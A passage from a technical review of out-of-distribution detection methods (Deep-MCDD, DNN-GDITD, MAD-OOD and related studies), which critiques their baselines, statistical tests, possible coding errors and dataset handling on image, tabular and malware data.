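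Accuracy rose in all six networks, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. Lee, Yu and Yu conclude that any existing network can gain accuracy by adopting the distance layer, but their results on the tabular digits contradict this. The loss may be a useful regulariser in deep convolutional networks and a handicap in a small one, but two network designs and one small network are too few to tell.

The image tests take their unknown examples from entirely different datasets, so they provide little evidence about detecting an unknown class photographed in the same way as the known ones. The tabular tests are better for assessing detection when known and unknown classes come from the same source, because they hold out a class from the same table.

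### A weak rival and a lenient threshold

Lee, Yu and Yu report rejection rates only at the threshold that accepts 85% of known inputs, which is less strict than the usual 95% standard. Even in the CIFAR-100 test with the biggest gain, Deep-MCDD rejected only 65% of the unknown images, which came from LSUN, while also rejecting 15% of the known ones.

A more serious problem is that Deep-MCDD was compared with a reduced version of the Mahalanobis method. Lee, Yu and Yu left out its input pre-processing and combination of layers because they objected to tuning on unknown data. But Lee and colleagues had also published results tuned on adversarial images. On the same pairs of datasets and the same types of network, their full method had a higher AUROC than Deep-MCDD in 17 of 18 cases. On CIFAR-100 against LSUN with a DenseNet, for example, it reached 97.9%, 13 points higher than Deep-MCDD. The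 comparison is rough, because the two papers trained their networks separately and may have prepared some test images differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Even the plain distance scored lower in the rerun than in the original paper. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, Lee and colleagues reported 93.9%, while the rerun gave 88.7%. The softmax score fell much less, from 89.9% to 88.6%. The original figure for the plain distance is also higher than Deep-MCDD's 87.0%.

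These doubts mainly affect the image results. On the gas data, Deep-MCDD had an AUROC of at least 96% whichever gas was left out, while the Mahalanobis distance fell to 69.9% in its worst run. However, no published test measures how well the Mahalanobis distance works on tables with its additions or later repairs.

### Four losses for rare classes

Chudasama and colleagues designed DNN-GDITD for tables in which one known class is rare. A detector can easily confuse a rare known class with an unknown one, because the training data contains few examples of the rare class and none of the unknown one. Fraud detection has this problem, since frauds of a known type are rare and new types keep appearing.

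The method keeps Deep-MCDD's isotropic Gaussians and negative log-density $D_k$. It assigns an input to the class with the highest $\zeta_k(x)=\sigma_k-D_k(x)$, the same score its rejection rule uses. Training minimises the unweighted sum of four losses.

- The pull loss is $D_y(x)$ for the correct class $y$, as in Deep-MCDD.
- The score loss should make the correct class's score positive and the other scores negative. It adds $\max(0,-\zeta_y)+\log(1+\zeta_y^2)$ for the correct class and a multiple of $e^{\zeta_k}$ for each of the others.
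- A focal loss compares the values $1/D_k$ across the classes.
- Another focal loss compares the scores $\zeta_k$.

A focal loss is a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. With $p$ as the probability of the correct class and $n$ as the number of examples of that class in the current batch, it is

$$-\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{\,n}}\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p.$$

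Chudasama and colleagues set $\gamma=1$, so an example with a probability of 0.9 contributes a tenth of its usual cross-entropy, and one with a probability of 0.5 contributes half.

The fraction in front is meant to give rare classes more weight, but unless the code differs from the paper, it hardly does so. The paper sets $\beta$ to one divided by the batch size, which is 0.005 for its batches of 200. The weight is then 1 for a class with a single example in the batch and 0.995 for a class with two or more. With $\beta=0.995$ instead, a class with ten examples would have a weight of 0.10 and a class with a hundred would have 0.013, so each example of the rarer class would count about eight times as much.

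The formula also requires a probability, and neither $1/D_k$ nor $\zeta_k$ is one. Presumably the code applies a softmax first. For the scores, that would give

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\sigma_k-D_k)}{\sum_j\exp(\sigma_j-D_j)},$$

which is Deep-MCDD's posterior with $\sigma_k$ in place of the learned bias. On this reading, DNN-GDITD contains both of Deep-MCDD's loss terms and adds two more.

Chudasama and colleagues trained versions with only one loss and versions with one loss removed, using the gas data with one gas held out.

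| Loss | AUPR with this loss alone | AUPR with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | 77.4% | 96.7% |
| Score | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| Focal loss on $1/D_k$ | 97.0% | 95.1% |
| Focal loss on $\zeta_k$ | 43.9% | 97.0% |

*AUPR for detecting the held-out gas; all four losses together gave 97.2%.*

The focal loss on $\zeta_k$ alone classified 99.6% of the known gases correctly but detected the unknown gas very poorly, as we would expect of a loss that depends only on the posterior. The focal loss on $1/D_k$ alone almost matched the full method. This is plausible because $1/D_k$ grows without limit as $D_k$ approaches zero from above, so the loss rewards both compact classes and separation. Adding the pull loss to the other three improved AUPR by only half a point. Results from a single held-out gas are weak evidence for ranking the losses, but they don't suggest that the method needs all four.

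### Tests with a shrinking minority class

Chudasama and colleagues tested DNN-GDITD on the gas data, DriveDiagnosis, the digits in tabular form, and a table of financial disputes that they synthesized from fraud records. For the disputes, first-party and third-party fraud were the known classes, and legitimate disputes were the unknown class. In each dataset, they held out only one class and chose another as the minority. They then gradually reduced the minority class to 10% of its original size, or 25% for the disputes.

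| Dataset | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Deep-MCDD | DNN-GDITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial disputes | 48.43% | 78.09% | 90.65% | 91.45% |
| Gas | 60.24% | 92.75% | 95.88% | 97.59% |
| DriveDiagnosis | 23.52% | 78.87% | 80.29% | 83.43% |
| Digits as tables | 80.14% | 81.07% | 91.36% | 93.16% |

*AUROC for the held-out class, with the full minority class.*

DNN-GDITD also had the highest AUROC at every smaller size of the minority class, so it won all 21 comparisons. Chudasama and colleagues report a p-value of about one in a million for this result. Their test treats the 21 comparisons as independent, but comparisons within a dataset share the same held-out class and most of the same data. If we count each dataset once, the result is four wins out of four, which has a p-value of 0.125 in a two-sided sign test.

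They also write that detection by the other methods drops drastically as the minority class shrinks, but their figures don't show a steady decline. On DriveDiagnosis, Deep-MCDD's AUROC fell from 80.3% with the full class to 75.3% with a quarter of it, rose to 83.0% with a fifth, and ended at 78.1% with a tenth. On the digits, its AUROC was slightly higher with a tenth of the minority class than with all of it. These swings look more like variation between runs than an effect of rarity, and they are larger than most of DNN-GDITD's advantages. On the gas data, Deep-MCDD does drop by almost four points at the two smallest sizes. But all five of its reported measures are the same to two decimal places for both sizes, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

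The baselines were weaker than in the Deep-MCDD paper. With the same DriveDiagnosis class held out, Lee, Yu and Yu reported an AUROC of 91.28% for the Mahalanobis distance and 83.65% for Deep-MCDD, both higher than DNN-GDITD's 83.43%. Chudasama and colleagues' reruns gave 78.87% and 80.29%. They trained Deep-MCDD by alternating between the network and the Gaussians, whereas Lee, Yu and Yu updated everything together. The data also differed. Chudasama and colleagues list 30,000 gas measurements and 120,000 rows for DriveDiagnosis, about twice the number in the public versions, and do not explain why. If the extra rows are copies or near-copies, some could have ended up in both the training and the test data.

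The methods recognized the rare class about equally well. When the minority gas class was cut to a tenth of its original size, its AUPR was 96.2% with both DNN-GDITD and Deep-MCDD and 96.0% with softmax. Softmax did slightly better on the digits. These results agree with the calculation above, in which the focal losses give rare classes almost no extra weight. DNN-GDITD may still detect unknown classes slightly better than Deep-MCDD, but these tests do not show that it solves the problem of rare classes.

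### Malware families

Malware analysts sort malicious programs into families, and new families keep appearing. Members of one family can look very different because malware writers encrypt or rewrite the code to avoid detection. This variety makes malware a hard test for a method that relies on each class fitting inside one compact sphere.

In the first stage of MAD-OOD, Ige and colleagues convert programs into images and apply their z-score rule to one spherical Gaussian per family. A second network makes the final decision using this result, an ordinary classifier's prediction and the image.

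The main result is an AUC of 0.911 for new malware (AUC is the same measure as AUROC, here on a scale from 0 to 1). The same table lists a separate AUC for each of 22 known families, ranging from 0.0059 to 0.993. Twelve of these are below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing. Such low values are hard to reconcile with the 93.8% accuracy that the paper reports for the dataset with the same AUC of 0.911.

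The values also rise almost in alphabetical order. Adposhel comes first in the alphabet and has 0.0059, InstallCore is near the middle and has 0.539, and Vilsel comes last and has 0.993. A simple programming mistake could cause this. Suppose the code computed each AUC from the number of the predicted class in an alphabetical list, instead of from a probability. With $K$ equally large classes and mostly correct predictions, the class in position $k$ would have an AUC of about

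$$\frac{k-1}{K-1},$$

which runs from 0 for the first class to 1 for the last. This explanation is a guess, and a few families do not fit the pattern. But if it is right, the 0.911 reflects where the new malware stood in the list of labels and says nothing about detection.

The paper is also inconsistent about its training data. According to the abstract, the method separates known from unknown malware without needing unknown samples in training. But in the description of the experiment, the training and validation sets contain known samples "along with sample representation from out-of-distribution set". If unknown families were in the training data, the task was much easier than the one in the abstract, and closer to outlier exposure.

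The table comparing MAD-OOD with eight other methods lists its false positive rate as 0.940, which would mean that it misclassified 94% of the negative examples. Another table repeats the whole row as the result for one malware dataset but labels the same number as a true positive rate. The values for the other eight methods are also labelled as false positive rates, so it is unclear what they measure. MAD-OOD's AUC in this comparison is 0.906, and the next best method's is 0.846.

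Ige and colleagues do not report results for the system without the Gaussian stage, or for a Mahalanobis score on the same network. Without these comparisons, the paper could not show whether the spheres improved the results, even if all the figures were sound. At present, it is not evidence of the method's performance on malware.

### A small test of the pull towards class centres

An ideal test would train the same network with and without the pull and change nothing else. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, came close by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without center loss, an older form of the pull. A small additional network then computed one score from a Mahalanobis distance on unit-length latent vectors, the similarity to the nearest class mean and the spread of the softmax probabilities.

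| | With center loss | Without center loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known images | 93.40% | 93.11% |
| AUROC, house numbers | 91.63% | 93.72% |
| AUROC, 50 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 89.55% | 90.79% |
| AUROC, random noise | 99.80% | 100.00% |
| AUROC, average | 93.66% | 94.83% |

The pull slightly improved accuracy but slightly worsened detection. Ray suggests that tight clusters reduce the gaps between classes or distort the covariance that the Mahalanobis distance relies on, but does not test either explanation.

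The evidence is weak because the comparison uses one training run per version. Five runs with center loss averaged an AUROC of 93.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so a difference of 1.2 points could easily be chance. The additional network also trained on 5,000 images of house numbers as examples of unknown images. A version trained with only noise as its unknown data averaged 93.8%, so the house numbers mattered less than we might expect.

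Ray cites Deep-MCDD but does not test it, and the center loss result does not directly apply to it because center loss keeps the ordinary softmax layer. Scaling the latent vectors to length 1 also removes any benefit that center loss's pull provides through their length. Still, the result agrees with the earlier results for DUQ without its gradient penalty and for supervised contrastive learning.

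### How training changes which score wins

Most of the studies above train one or two networks and compare several scores on them. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) examined how far such results depend on how the network is trained. They compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, including stronger image augmentation, training against adversarial examples, contrastive learning and longer training schedules. They tested 21 post hoc scores on every network, using eight collections of unknown images grouped into four categories.

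Krumpl and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The category of unknown images accounted for 34%. The combination of training method and score accounted for another 21%, far more than either the training method or the score by itself. A score that does well on one network can therefore do badly on another with the same design and training data. When they left out the unknown images most similar to ImageNet, which all scores detect poorly, the combination's share rose to 33%.

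The results also qualify the link that Vaze and colleagues had found between accuracy and detection. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and fell slightly beyond it. Many of the most accurate versions used training methods such as blending pairs of images, which compress the latent space and make known and unknown inputs overlap more. Several popular scores performed best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, the network researchers usually use to develop them.

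Scores based on distances and feature statistics varied less than output-based scores between known images that the network had classified correctly and those it had misclassified. Krumpl and colleagues measured the AUROC against unknown images separately for these two groups. The highest softmax probability reached 90.7% for the correctly classified images but only 67.7% for the misclassified ones. The distance to the nearest neighbours reached 89.1% and 84.0%, and GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, reached 89.7% for both. For networks with unusual training, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, including the relative Mahalanobis distance.

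In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) also varied the architecture. They compared 22 scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch and on a vision transformer that they fine-tuned after pre-training, and looked for the group of scores statistically tied for best. They also sorted the unknown datasets into near, middle and far by their similarity to the known images.

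| Unknown images | Convolutional network | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy, maximum logit | no consistent winner |
| Middle | energy and scores based on class centres or boundaries | error in reconstructing the latent vector |
| Far | scores based on class centres, boundaries or neighbours | part of the latent vector outside the usual subspace |

The Mahalanobis distance rarely reached the top group on either network. Scaling the latent vectors to length 1, as Müller and Hein proposed, improved it in 93% of the comparisons on the convolutional network and 61% of those on the transformer, but usually not enough to reach the top group. In a separate test on ImageNet networks, the scaled version was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score. Removing the directions of least variance from the latent vectors also improved the Mahalanobis distance in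 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect these patterns with neural collapse. Scores based on class centres did best where the classes were compact and the class means lined up with the softmax weights, as in the convolutional networks. The fine-tuned transformers had collapsed much less. The researchers used eight measurements of collapse on the training data to predict a useful shortlist of scores for a different convolutional design. For each network, they measured the gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22. This gap was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap left by using the best single score for every network. The prediction did not transfer to transformers or to a set of 47 ImageNet networks, where a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

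Scores based on class centres might therefore work particularly well with a network trained for compact Gaussian classes, but neither study includes one. Krumpl and colleagues state that none of their 56 versions was optimised for detecting unknown inputs. The three training methods of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier change the loss or add an output for confidence, and none fits a Gaussian to each class. They cite Harun and colleagues, who controlled the degree of collapse in training and found that more collapse improved detection, the opposite of Ray's result.

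### Known classes from new sources

Deep-MCDD's tabular tests have another gap. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied tables whose rows come from identifiable sources, such as different sellers, users or periods. Tests usually split the rows at random, so every source appears in both the training and the test data. In practice, a system often encounters known classes from new sources. It should accept a familiar kind of product from a new seller and reject an unfamiliar kind.

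Wu and colleagues tested eight detectors of unknown classes on tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and classify new rows by comparing them with labelled examples, without further training. On six tasks, they replaced the test rows from known classes with rows of the same classes from new sources, and kept the rows from unknown classes the same. AUROC fell for all eight detectors, by 5 to 16 points. In a dataset of hand gestures, the median top probability was 0.98 for known classes from familiar sources, 0.76 for an unknown class and 0.51 for known classes from new sources. A threshold on that probability would therefore tend to reject rows of known classes from new sources before rows of the unknown class.

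In the standard gas experiment, Lee, Yu and Yu used five-fold cross-validation and mention no separation by date. If they assigned the measurements to the five parts at random, as is usual, the training data included every stage of the sensors' drift. Testing on months later than those in the training data would be harder, but it is unclear how much performance would drop. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, two models trained on the table itself lost 2 and 5 points with a softmax score, compared with about 9 for the foundation models.

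The study's detector, CCD, sets aside some of the sources, scores them as if they were new and uses the results to calibrate several distances and the model's confidence. On 14 tables whose test data came only from new sources, its AUROC was 7.4 points higher than that of a nearest-neighbour score chosen to be least sensitive to new sources. The models stay frozen, so the study does not cover training a network for class Gaussians. Part of the idea would still apply to Deep-MCDD, since an engineer could set its threshold using measurements from later months than the training data.

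We still lack a controlled experiment that separates the effect of the Gaussian training from the effects of the score, the network and the choice of baseline. Such an experiment would train the same network several times with softmax alone, with the pull added and with the full Deep-MCDD loss, then apply the same scores, including the repaired Mahalanobis distances and nearest neighbours, to all the trained networks. The result would be relevant to the sixth gas if the experiment used held-out classes from the same source, a 95% acceptance threshold and a test period later than the training data.
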